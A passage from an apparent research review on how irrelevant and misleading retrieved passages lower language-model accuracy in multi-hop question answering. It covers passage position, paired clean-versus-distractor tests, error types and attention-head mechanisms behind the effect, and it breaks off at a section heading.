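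Liu and colleagues also tested possible causes of the curve. A base model that had not been trained to follow instructions showed the same shape, so that training was not the cause. Models with larger input windows did no better than their smaller-window versions on prompts that fitted into both. Most language models process a prompt from left to right, so they process the passages before the question. Putting the question both before and after the material made performance on a simple lookup task almost perfect, but it hardly changed the results for question answering.

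Comparing the results for 10, 20 and 30 passages does not show whether number or length matters, because total length increases with the number of passages. The same applies to *NanoKnow*, which cut each distractor to 200 words, the same length as the answer passage. The small nanochat model's accuracy fell from 49.2% without distractors to 44.7% with one and 37.8% with four when the answer passage was furthest from the question. *NanoKnow* also found that the model did worst when the answer passage was between distractors.

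The U-shape does not appear in every test. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models mostly favour the text nearest the end. In long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. Chroma tried eleven positions for its planted sentence and found no notable difference between them. Training can also weaken the effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a version of Mistral-7B trained on questions whose answers depend on short segments within a long text. The training was meant to teach the model that any position can hold important information, and it greatly reduced the weakness in the middle.

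### Order in real search results

The experiments that revealed the position effect moved one gold passage around among distractors. A real search can return several useful passages or none, and misleading passages also tend to rank near the top. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested whether order still matters under these conditions. Several of them had also worked on *The Power of Noise* and *The Distracting Effect*. The team used the distracting effect to classify passages as hard or weak distractors.

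They first ran a controlled test with five passages, where position 5 was closest to the question. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B in percent, averaged over three datasets.

| Distractors | Gold at 1 | Gold at 2 | Gold at 3 | Gold at 4 | Gold at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| One hard, at position 3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| One hard, at position 5 | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

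Every prompt has five passages, so the number of passages can't explain the differences in the table. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by six to seven points on average. Moving the gold passage among weak distractors changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. The position of the hard distractor had the smallest effect. For the gold positions that appear in both of the last two rows, accuracy was about 1.2 points lower with the hard distractor next to the question than with it in the middle.

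Passages in certain positions thus influence the model more, whether they are useful or misleading. In a test without the gold passage, a hard distractor had a distracting effect of 36% to 44% at either end of the prompt and 28% to 34% in the middle.

For the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues gave four models the top five or ten search results in several orders. Some orders put the highest-ranked passages where a model uses evidence best, and others kept likely distractors out of the positions where they do the most harm. Almost none did significantly better than a random order. Llama-3.3-70B with five passages scored between 74.3% and 75.5% across all the orders. The only significant gain was about two points, for Qwen 2.5 7B with ten passages and no reranker.

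Their explanation is that the benefits and harms cancel out. With embedding search, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten, so an order that favours highly ranked passages also favours some misleading ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Each passage's position would also matter less if the search returned several relevant ones. The model's memory may have hidden some of the effect too, since Llama-3.3-70B answered 92% of the questions in TriviaQA, one of the three datasets, without any passages.

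The questions in this study were single-hop. For MuSiQue, which has multi-hop questions, Iratni and colleagues put the gold passages at the beginning, middle or end of a five-passage prompt, and exact match was 54.5%, 53.9% and 55.7%, respectively. These differences are small, but they come from Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model that can use later passages when processing earlier ones. Liu and colleagues found that such models were fairly insensitive to order when the prompt was no longer than those used in training. On multi-hop questions, order could matter more for the left-to-right models that most systems use, especially if the two gold passages are far apart.

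### What a shorter prompt would remove

In short prompts, the content of the distractors appears to matter more than their length or order. Order can lower scores by a few points with five passages, and it lowered some older models' scores far more with 20 or 30. Length matters mainly in very long prompts, where it also makes distractors more harmful. The effect of the number of documents alone is still unclear, because Levy and colleagues removed rival information together with the documents.

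Shortening a prompt removes most of the harm from length and position, since a list of two or three passages has almost no middle. In one of Chroma's tests, all models did better with about 300 tokens of relevant chat history than with the full history of about 113,000. But the short version also left out the distractors, so the gain is not due to length alone. Much of the gap for the Claude models arose because they declined to answer when the long history seemed ambiguous.

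Shortening a prompt can leave rival answers in and remove the correct one, depending on what is cut. If a system keeps only the passage about the team and the one about the Maple Leaf Arena's 4,500 spectators, the arena prompt is still misleading and no longer contains the correct capacity. When Iratni and colleagues used real search results and retrieved exactly as many passages as each MuSiQue question needed, instead of always five, exact match fell from 14.1% to 12.8% because some gold passages ranked too low to be included.

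Sub-question decomposition shortens the final step's prompt in particular. If that step receives only sub-answers, the model has little text to read and no long list of documents. But the model still has to find those sub-answers among the original passages. If it wrongly names the Maple Leaf Arena as the team's home, the final prompt will contain that error even though it is short.

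## How do errors among distractors differ from errors with a clean context?

When a prompt contains distractors, a wrong answer may still have another cause. If a model answers 4,000 to the arena question, it has taken the wrong number from a gold passage, and it could make the same mistake with a clean context. If it answers 4,500, the number almost certainly comes from the invented passage about the Maple Leaf Arena. Most wrong answers are harder to trace, so it is more reliable to ask every question twice, with and without distractors.

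### The paired test

In a paired test, a model answers the same questions with a clean context and again with distractors in the prompt. Nothing else changes. Each question then has one of four outcomes. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions:

| | Right with distractors | Wrong with distractors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with a clean context | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Wrong with a clean context | 4 | 16 | 20 |
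| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The distractor drop is 18 points, the difference between 22 losses and 4 gains. The same drop could come from 18 losses and no gains, or from 38 losses and 20 gains, so the number of losses and gains can't be determined from the totals alone.

Distractors could have lowered accuracy only on the 22 questions that the model answered correctly with a clean context but incorrectly among distractors. The model gave 38 wrong answers among distractors in total, but it had also failed the other 16 questions with a clean context, so removing the distractors would not have helped. The distractors may have changed which mistake the model made on some of those 16.

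The 22 are only candidates, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without distractors. If it answers once under each condition, the chance of a loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of a gain is the same. Twenty such questions would produce about four losses and four gains even though the distractors had no effect.

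To rule out chance, researchers have to run each question several times with distractors and several times without. If the model answers correctly in ten of ten runs without distractors but only one of ten with them, the distractors clearly caused the errors. If it drops from six of ten to four of ten, the difference could easily be chance.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable token, removes most of this variation. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) used this setting in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* but warn that scores can still vary by a fraction of a percentage point between runs, because of small rounding differences when the software processes many prompts together.

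For the questions as a group, McNemar's test checks whether the losses (b) outnumber the gains (c) by more than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(22-4)^2}{22+4} \approx 12.5$$

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value this high would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The result shows that the distractors lowered accuracy, but not which of the 22 losses they caused.

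A borderline answer can also flip because of any change to the prompt, even a harmless one. An extra run with a random passage gives a rough measure of this. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) reports the share of a model's right answers that stay right when one more passage is added to the prompt. In the invented example above, this share would be 58/80, or 72.5%. On Natural Questions, 97.3% of GPT-4o-mini's right answers stayed right with a random passage, and 90.9% did with a passage that GPT-3.5 had written to resemble the question. So about 3% of the answers changed with almost any addition, and the content of the written passage probably accounts for most of the remaining loss. The prompt already contained five search results, so it held distractors before the extra passage was added.

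### Studies that report only totals

Few studies publish the four counts. *EfficientRAG* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ran the right conditions for a paired test, giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B no passages, only the gold passages, or the gold passages mixed with irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest with only the gold passages, lower with the mixture, and lowest with no passages. But the comparison reports only average accuracy for each condition, so readers can't count how many answers changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when irrelevant passages were added.

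Total scores limit how many errors distractors can account for. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,246 MuSiQue questions that need two passages. It scored 40.5% with only those two passages and an average of 23.3% when the prompt also held 16 distractors. Since the model answered only 40.5 of every 100 questions correctly without distractors, they can account for at most 40.5 of the 76.7 wrong answers per 100 questions when they are present. At least 36 wrong answers per 100 questions therefore have another cause, even though the drop in accuracy was very large.

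Results from search systems also suggest that many errors occur without distractors. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for keeping linked Wikipedia pages together in the prompt. Its answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 48.8% exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57.3% on HotpotQA when it received the gold pages alone. When search agents had put every gold page among ten passages, it scored 43.8% and 51.3%. These are drops of five and six points, but the two sets of scores may not cover the same questions. Agents probably find all the gold pages more often for easy questions, in which case the real drop would be larger.

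Other analyses measure the share of wrong answers for which the search had found the evidence. *PRISM* (2025), which presents another search system for multi-hop questions, counts the evidence as found when every gold passage was retrieved, and reports about 37% on HotpotQA, 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 53% on MuSiQue. Zarrinkia and colleagues report a much higher share, 78.8%, for an 8-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, counting the evidence as found when every entity needed for the answer appears somewhere in the retrieved text. These errors are often called reasoning or reading errors, but without a run of the same questions with a clean context, they could equally be distractor errors.

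*FanOutQA* (Zhu, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) also compared three conditions, none with a clean context. Each of its 1,034 questions requires at least five Wikipedia articles. The models answered closed-book, with Wikipedia search, or with the relevant articles supplied (the evidence-provided setting). Those articles average 172,000 tokens per question, and most of that text doesn't help with the answer. A better score in the evidence-provided setting could therefore come from having the right articles or from having fewer wrong ones.

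*FanOutQA* tested models from 2023, and most did worse with search than without it. As retrieved text filled the prompt, they stopped answering the question and summarised the last passage instead, an error that short prompts rarely cause. Models with larger input windows did this less often.

### Errors that need no distractors

The table below illustrates the main types of error with the arena question. The first four can occur with or without distractors.

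| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure to combine facts | The model finds the team's arena but says the capacity is unknown |
| Memory overriding the text | 4,250, the number a model gave from memory in *DRAGIN* |
| Wrong answer form | "3,677 spectators", if only "3,677" counts |
| Faulty label | 3,677, if the reference answer is wrongly 4,000 |
| Wrong entity of the right type | The capacity of some other arena |
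| Wrong bridge entity | The model takes the Maple Leaf Arena for the team's home |
| False chain | 4,500, from the two invented passages together |
| Answering when evidence is missing | Any number, if the search missed the passage on the Colisée |

Bhuiya and colleagues reported the best-known figure on failure to combine facts. They gave Llama-2-13B 1,000 HotpotQA questions and the two sub-questions that make up each one. For 25% of the questions, the model answered both sub-questions correctly but got the whole question wrong. The prompts may have included HotpotQA's usual distractors, so some of these failures could be distractor errors. Still, the model could find each fact when asked for it directly.

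To study errors of this kind, researchers need to know whether the passages contain enough information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. A passage that says Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to tell where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The definition doesn't use the reference answer, so a context that supports a wrong answer can also count as sufficient.

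A context can be sufficient however many distractors it contains, and it can be clean but insufficient if the gold passages lack a necessary fact. Such gaps may be common. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label 500 MuSiQue questions with their supplied passages, and it rated 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, although the dataset includes gold passages for every question. They had cut the text at 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made practically no difference.

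The model's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test examples, but those examples came from other datasets, so the labels may be less reliable for MuSiQue. However, *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar result. In 27.3% of the hops it examined, the search had found the gold passage but the passage did not contain the needed fact. No method of handling distractors can fix such a question, so in a paired test its answer will usually be wrong in both runs.

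Models also made mistakes when the context was sufficient, and they gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues traced some of these errors to the model failing to combine facts or do the arithmetic, and others to a reference answer that conflicted with the source. They couldn't determine the cause of a substantial number.

The effect of memory on errors is harder to isolate. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, rewrote the gold passages of MuSiQue questions, replacing the real answer at every step with a fictional name. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match score fell from 59.1% with the original gold passages to 50.9% with the rewritten ones, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 35.0% to 24.8%. Yun and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts.

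That is probably part of the explanation, but memory may also have helped the models with the original passages, and it could not help with the rewritten ones. Both models scored zero when Yun and colleagues tested them without passages, but this shows only that they could not guess the fictional answers, not how many of the real answers they knew.

Some answers are marked wrong only because of their form, and how many depends on the scoring. *HopWeaver* (2025), which generates multi-hop questions automatically, reviews the 49 questions out of 100 on which GPT-4o's answer did not exactly match the reference. In 29 of them the reasoning was wrong. Most of the other 20 answers were correct but worded differently, for example giving a full name where the reference had only a surname. Zhang and colleagues estimate that more lenient scoring would raise their MuSiQue results by 8 to 15 points.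 If distractors make a model's answers longer, a paired test scored by exact match would record losses even where the model had found the right fact.

Reference answers can be out of date. One question in Natural Questions asks how many countries are part of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and the reference answer is 14. Park and Lee show a case in which the search returned a 2017 passage that gives 14 and a 2018 passage that gives 15. The model answered 15, which counts as an error. Another of their examples asks for the largest city in Ohio. The model answered Cincinnati and the reference answer is Cleveland, but the largest city is Columbus.

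### Errors that distractors introduce

The simplest distractor error is choosing a wrong entity of the right type. A model in Park and Lee's study was asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics and answered Yuval Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager whom one of the retrieved passages describes as a first prize winner in 2012. The answer fits the question's wording because he won a first prize, but it was a different prize.

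Checking whether the wrong answer appears in a distractor misses many of the errors that distractors cause. In another test, Park and Lee added a passage that states a false answer. GPT-4o-mini switched away from 25.2% of its previously correct answers on Natural Questions, giving the planted answer in 16.1% of cases and some other response in 9.0%. A search for the planted answer would miss more than a third of these changes. Passages that contradict the gold passage are also a harsher test than most distractors, since a model has no certain way to determine which passage is right.

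A wrong bridge entity introduces the error earlier. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to find where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. Its first search returned the page on Nancy Lincoln, which links to her husband, Thomas Lincoln, but the agent then searched for Joseph Hanks. The agent made this mistake while searching, but a model can also make it while reading a fixed set of passages, and then even a careful second step produces the wrong answer.

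The model may also overlook the right passage without choosing a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling models which two of the 18 documents contained the answer. When those documents were in the last third of the prompt, the hint raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points. They conclude that much of the loss comes from failing to find the evidence, and that the models can often combine the facts once they find them. Because the hint also reduces the task from 18 documents to two, they treat these gains as an upper limit on the errors caused by overlooked evidence.

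In the multi-hop experiments, scores depended on the position of each gold document but hardly on the distance between the two, a question the single-hop experiments on order had left open. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both documents in the first third of the prompt, 18.7% with both in the middle third and 21.5% with one in each. One badly placed document lowered the score almost as much as two, probably because a multi-hop answer fails if either fact is missing.

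Models in search systems often answer without the evidence they need, because the search often fails to find every gold passage. Park and Lee told models to reply "unanswerable" if the passages did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, when no retrieved passage contained the reference answer, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 still gave a wrong answer to 95.8% of questions and GPT-4o-mini to 53.9%. Gemma gave fewer wrong answers to these questions, but it also rejected 28.6% of the questions it could have answered, so abstaining more often isn't a complete solution.

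Joren and colleagues found that retrieved text can make models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Many of the extra answers were correct, since models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others drew on the model's memory to supply missing information. A rule against answering without full evidence would block these correct answers too.

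### Building a false chain

False chains are the distractor error most specific to multi-hop questions. Bhuiya and colleagues built theirs from HotpotQA questions that people had already split into two sub-questions. A program first found a detail that could be changed without making the sub-question nonsensical. In the arena question, a language model suggested replacing "home" with "playoff". If the detail was a name, GPT-4 invented another name of the same type.

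GPT-4 then invented an answer to the altered first sub-question, inserted it into the second sub-question, and invented an answer to that too. It wrote one Wikipedia-style passage for each step, with instructions not to contradict the gold passages. The new passages replaced some of the usual distractors, so every prompt still had two gold passages and eight others.

One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is Spy Hunter, and GPT-4 correctly named Adam Dawes as the remake's creator. When the prompt included invented passages about Road Blaster, a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and its 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields, GPT-4 answered Fields instead. The invented passages match every detail in the question except the company.

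All the models lost accuracy. The table shows F1:

| Model | Usual distractors | With invented passages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 14.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24.4 |

Four invented passages lowered scores more than two did. GPT-3.5's score fell from 76.6 to 56.0 on the questions with two and from 78.5 to 43.1 on those with four. Bhuiya and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 250 questions, and its score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

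These losses measure the effect of replacing ordinary distractors with misleading ones. They are not distractor drops in this report's sense, because the comparison prompt already had eight distractors. The number of passages stays the same and the invented passages are slightly shorter than the ones they replace, so the losses can't be explained by more passages or longer ones.

The false chain explains less of the loss in performance than the method's design suggests. In some tests, Bhuiya and colleagues took the invented passages from different chains, so the passages did not connect. Llama-2-13B lost 7.0 points with unconnected passages and 15.2 with connected ones, and Llama-2-70B lost 12.8 and 15.6 respectively. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with unconnected passages (25.2 against 23.8). For the larger models, most of the harm came from passages that each looked relevant to one step, and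 connecting them into a complete false chain added at most 2.8 points.

Writing out the steps did not prevent the errors. Bhuiya and colleagues' published prompt tells the model to split the question into sub-questions and answer each before giving a final answer. The model did this in a single reply with every passage in its context, so the test does not cover systems that answer each sub-question separately. Taking the most common of several sampled answers helped Llama-2-13B a little, reducing its drop in score from 19.4 to 16.2 points.

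Bhuiya and colleagues checked the passages by hand and discarded 13 that contradicted the gold passages. They also asked five people to answer 49 of the questions and concluded that the distractors do not mislead humans. The evidence for this is rather thin, because no group answered the same questions without the invented passages. The participants also saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options, yet they averaged 70.6%. At least one of the five was right on 95.9% of the questions, which suggests that the questions remained answerable.

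AddDoc, an attack that Yichen Jiang and Mohit Bansal introduced in 2019, did not lower these models' F1 scores. It adds passages that share much of the question's wording, and it had badly misled earlier models trained on HotpotQA. On 2,000 AddDoc examples, Llama-2-13B's F1 went from 50.3 to 51.7, Llama-2-70B's went from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral's stayed at 58.0. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that no name links an AddDoc passage to another passage. A model that resists one kind of distractor may therefore be misled by another.

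### False chains and newer models

*CRiT-QA* repeats the idea with models from 2025 and, unlike the earlier study, includes a version with only gold passages. Yun and colleagues rewrote those passages with fictional names, then generated one false chain for every hop, so that each chain left the correct path at a different step. The false chains lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match from 50.9% to 47.7% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 24.8% to 19.3%. F1 fell by 4.7 and 6.0 points, respectively.

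These are true distractor drops, and they are much smaller than both the losses in the 2024 study and the 50 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost to hard negatives in NoisyBench, which also used MuSiQue questions. The passages and scoring differ too much to say why. Yun and colleagues mention a possible weakness in their test, since text written by a language model may have stylistic traits that models can exploit.

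Accuracy in *CRiT-QA* also falls as questions require more hops. GPT-4o's F1 was 52.8 on two-hop questions and 36.5 on four-hop ones. Four-hop questions come with more false chains as well as more steps, and Yun and colleagues do not report gold-only scores for each hop count, so the fall may have little to do with the distractors.

Models that write long reasoning before they answer may be more resistant to distractors. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode did at least as well with 16 distractors added as with the gold documents alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distractors may prompt the model to check its work more carefully. The result conflicts with NoisyBench, where longer reasoning was associated with more errors, and it comes from one small model. The tests also used MuSiQue's ordinary distractors, which include no false chains written to mislead.

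### Skipping a hop

A small drop in accuracy when distractors are added can also mean that the distractors were too weak to expose faulty reasoning. A model can sometimes skip a hop because only one paragraph fits, as with the HotpotQA question about a satirical novel. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) investigated how common such shortcuts are.

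A model with no means of connecting two paragraphs reached 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA, close to the best multi-hop models of the time. It processed each paragraph separately, proposed an answer from each one and kept the answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain it. People could also answer without following every hop. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, they scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two gold paragraphs was missing.

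The team then examined 100 of these questions by hand. Only 27 required both hops. Another 35 were solvable in one hop because the distractors were weak, usually because only one paragraph mentioned the type of thing the question asked for. For 26 more, part of the question was enough to find the answer. Eight had only one hop to begin with, and four had wrong or ambiguous labels.

Harder distractors initially exposed the shortcut. Min and colleagues searched for paragraphs that their single-paragraph model mistook for the source of the answer and used them as the eight distractors, which lowered its F1 to 46.8. After they retrained the model on similar distractors, its F1 recovered to 60.1, although it still could not connect two paragraphs. A model can therefore become robust to a particular set of distractors by learning what they look like.

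Language models also skip hops. Bhuiya and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B questions without the passage containing the bridge entity, and it still scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on a similar set with all the passages. In their test with sub-questions, the model got at least one sub-question wrong for about a fifth of the questions it answered correctly.

This complicates the paired test, because skipping a hop is easiest with a clean context. The clean prompt for the arena question mentions only one arena, so a model can answer 3,677 without checking where the Maineiacs played. If the added distractors are about hockey players and league seasons, the shortcut still works and the model's accuracy doesn't drop. If they include the capacity of another arena, a model that relied on the shortcut has to guess between the two, and the question may count as a loss. The distractor caused that error,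 but the model hadn't identified the bridge entity with the clean context either.

A third run, with the passage about the team removed, can help distinguish these cases. If the model still answers 3,677, it is probably skipping the hop or answering from memory, and a closed-book run can check for memory. Questions that the model gets right only when both gold passages are present are the best for measuring whether distractors disrupt multi-hop reasoning.

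## What happens inside the model when it reads irrelevant text?

A distractor can change an answer only by changing the numbers the model computes from the prompt. Researchers can inspect those numbers in open-weight models and alter them to see how the output changes.

A language model keeps a vector for every token in the prompt. Each layer adds to these vectors, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, which add information from earlier tokens to the vectors of later ones. Feed-forward blocks (MLPs) process each token's vector separately and often add facts associated with that token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the prompt's last token into logits, one score for each possible next token. Raising one token's logit by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

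### Words from the prompt become more likely

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan et al., 2025) found that a model gives a word a higher logit simply because the word appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect the paper calls contextual entrainment. In the tests, a short text came before a factual prompt such as "Greece is located on the continent of". The text was a related fact ("Japan is in Asia"), an unrelated fact or a single random word such as "Promotion". Even the random word became more likely as the next token. Most of these words start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text could multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

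To find the attention heads involved in entrainment, Niu and colleagues attached a learnable on/off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capitals, this turned off 36 heads. With all heads on, a distracting statement moved the distracting word from an average rank of 1,757 among possible next tokens to 38. With those 36 heads off, the statement moved it only to 1,290. But the correct capital ranked first on average in every condition, so entrainment made the distracting word more likely without changing the answer.

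The search returned a different set of heads for each type of fact, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026) partly correct this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They searched across 19 types of relation at once and selected 80 heads, 75 of which also appeared in at least one of the sets for a single relation.

Turning off shared attention heads reduces entrainment more than it improves accuracy. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a whole sentence from its prompt. Turning off 2% to 4% of the heads roughly halved this effect in six models. A true but irrelevant statement had lowered their average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and turning off the heads raised it only to 64.5%. Much of the remaining loss came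 from one model, the base version of Gemma-2-9B, whose accuracy fell to 7.8% and barely recovered. The other five regained a little under half of the accuracy they had lost.

### The intrusion pathway

Entrainment explains why a word's logit rises when the word appears in the prompt, but the correct answer's logit can also fall. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *The Intrusion Pathway*. Their running example is "The capital of Germany is", and the table shows how different texts placed before it change the logit of "Berlin".

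| Text before the question | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

"Computers are useful" lowers Berlin's logit by 1.1, which alone divides Berlin's odds by three, even though the sentence mentions no other city. The sentence about Paris doesn't answer the question either, but it raises Berlin's logit, probably because it shows what kind of answer to give.

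Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect through five open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. They first examined the MLPs, which add associated facts to the vector for "Germany". The irrelevant sentence barely changed this process, so the model still had its information about Germany. But the MLPs also added related words to the vector for "Computers", although the question has nothing to do with computers.

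Some attention heads then copy content from the irrelevant words to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the information at one word's position with that of another word and kept the attention weights fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the new word.

Another group of heads, in the middle layers, picks out text that could contain the answer. These heads gave about 1% of their attention to the irrelevant text, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the prompt. The model can therefore separate relevant from irrelevant text at this stage and still lose support for the right answer.

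The researchers located part of that loss in what they call intrusion heads, most of them in the later layers. They scored each head by how much its direct support for the correct answer fell when irrelevant text was added, weighted by how much attention it gave that text. With the question alone, these heads attend mainly to the question and to the marker that opens the prompt. When "Computers are useful" comes before the question, some of that attention moves to the new sentence. This increases the heads' support for words related to computers, but what they take from the sentence has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support because the heads now contribute less from the question.

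The intrusion heads seem to take information directly from the irrelevant text rather than depend on the copying heads in a simple chain. When the researchers removed the copying heads' influence on where the intrusion heads attend, the predictions hardly changed. The intrusion heads also differ from the entrainment heads, since none of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals.

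The intrusion heads explain much more of the loss in some models than in others. Resetting the top 20 heads' outputs to their values without the irrelevant text recovered 93% of the drop in the correct answer's logit in GPT-2 XL, but only 24% in Llama-3.1-8B and 18% in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant statements raised the correct answer's logit on average, so there was no loss to recover. Neutral filler of the same length also produced much of the reduction in the heads' support for the correct answer, so the meaning of the irrelevant sentence may matter less than the presence of extra text.

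### Blocking the heads, and replacing the final state

Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out heads that help retrieve useful evidence. They then masked these heads' attention from the last position to the context. Across four tasks, including HotpotQA, this recovered on average 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Masking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve evidence, recovered only 31%.

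The HotpotQA test started from a clean context with two gold paragraphs and added up to eight others, so it measures a true distractor drop. With eight added, exact match in percent was:

| Model | Gold only | With distractors | Ten heads masked | Final state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 18 | 47 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 24 | 58 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 22 | 52 | 52 |
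| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 18 | 38 | 42 |

The mask recovered more than half of the drop in every model here. With four added paragraphs, however, it changed accuracy by at most four points, even though accuracy had already dropped by 10 to 32 points. It is unclear why the mask works so much better with more distractors. The accuracies without the mask are all multiples of two points, but several of the masked accuracies are not, so the masked runs may have used a different number of questions.

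The last column comes from a second intervention. The researchers ran the model on the clean prompt, saved the vector at the last position in a late layer, and inserted it at the same point in the run with distractors. They repeated this for every token the model generated. This recovered an average of 97.6% of the lost accuracy across the four tasks.

This works only as a probe, because it requires a clean run of the same question. Anyone who knows which passages to remove for the clean run could just use that run's answer. The probe also reveals less about the cause than the 97.6% recovery suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement happens at layer 30 of 32, where the vector already nearly determines the answer. High recovery therefore shows that the last two layers do little further damage, but not where the damage began.

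The mask doesn't require a clean run, but someone must specify which part of the prompt to block. In a test that placed an irrelevant statement and a helpful one before the question, blocking a similar set of heads from attending to both statements made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models. The same problem arises when a prompt mixes gold passages and distractors.

The evidence for the pathway itself is narrower than the HotpotQA test. Most of the experiments placed an irrelevant sentence of about 12 tokens, and some a paragraph of about 100 tokens, before a prompt that tested simple recall or asked which person in a sentence received something. The models were small, and most had no instruction tuning. None of the prompts required the model to combine two passages.

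### When the text contains a rival answer

The invented passage on the Maple Leaf Arena gives the model another number to choose, which "Computers are useful" does not. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, studied this kind of competition with statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". The model had to repeat the code after reading other text. An attention head divides its attention among all tokens, and the share that goes to the evidence is

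$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}},$$

where s* is the score the head gives the evidence and the sum covers every other token. Suppose the evidence has a value of 10,000 for e^s* and each of 1,000 filler tokens has a value of 1. The evidence then gets 91% of the attention. Adding one rival with the same score as the evidence cuts this to 48%, while another 1,000 filler tokens would cut it only to 83%.

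Liu's results are consistent with this. Neutral filler barely affected accuracy in most of the five models, which had at most 3 billion parameters. Statements about the codes of other things also did little harm in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one statement gave the river a different code. The attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much support the correct code lost, while text length explained at most 8%. Like the attention result in NoisyBench, this is a correlation, because Liu did not alter the attention to see whether accuracy changed.

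The test also overstates how much harm most distractors do. If two statements give the river different codes, nothing in the prompt shows which is right, so even a perfect reader could only guess. The Maple Leaf Arena passages don't contradict the gold passages in this way.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested models on a conflict that can be resolved. The models had to infer a rule, such as an arithmetic operation, from several worked examples, one of which followed a different rule. This example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average. When it made Qwen3-4B change a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed that example's rule in 81% of cases.

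Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors detected both rules in the early and middle layers. A preference between them emerged only in the late layers, where some attention heads reduced their support for the correct rule. This suggests that misleading text gives the model a second candidate, and that the error occurs when the model chooses between the two. The intrusion experiments used unrelated sentences, which exclude this kind of error by design, so their results may not explain false chains.

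### Model size and training

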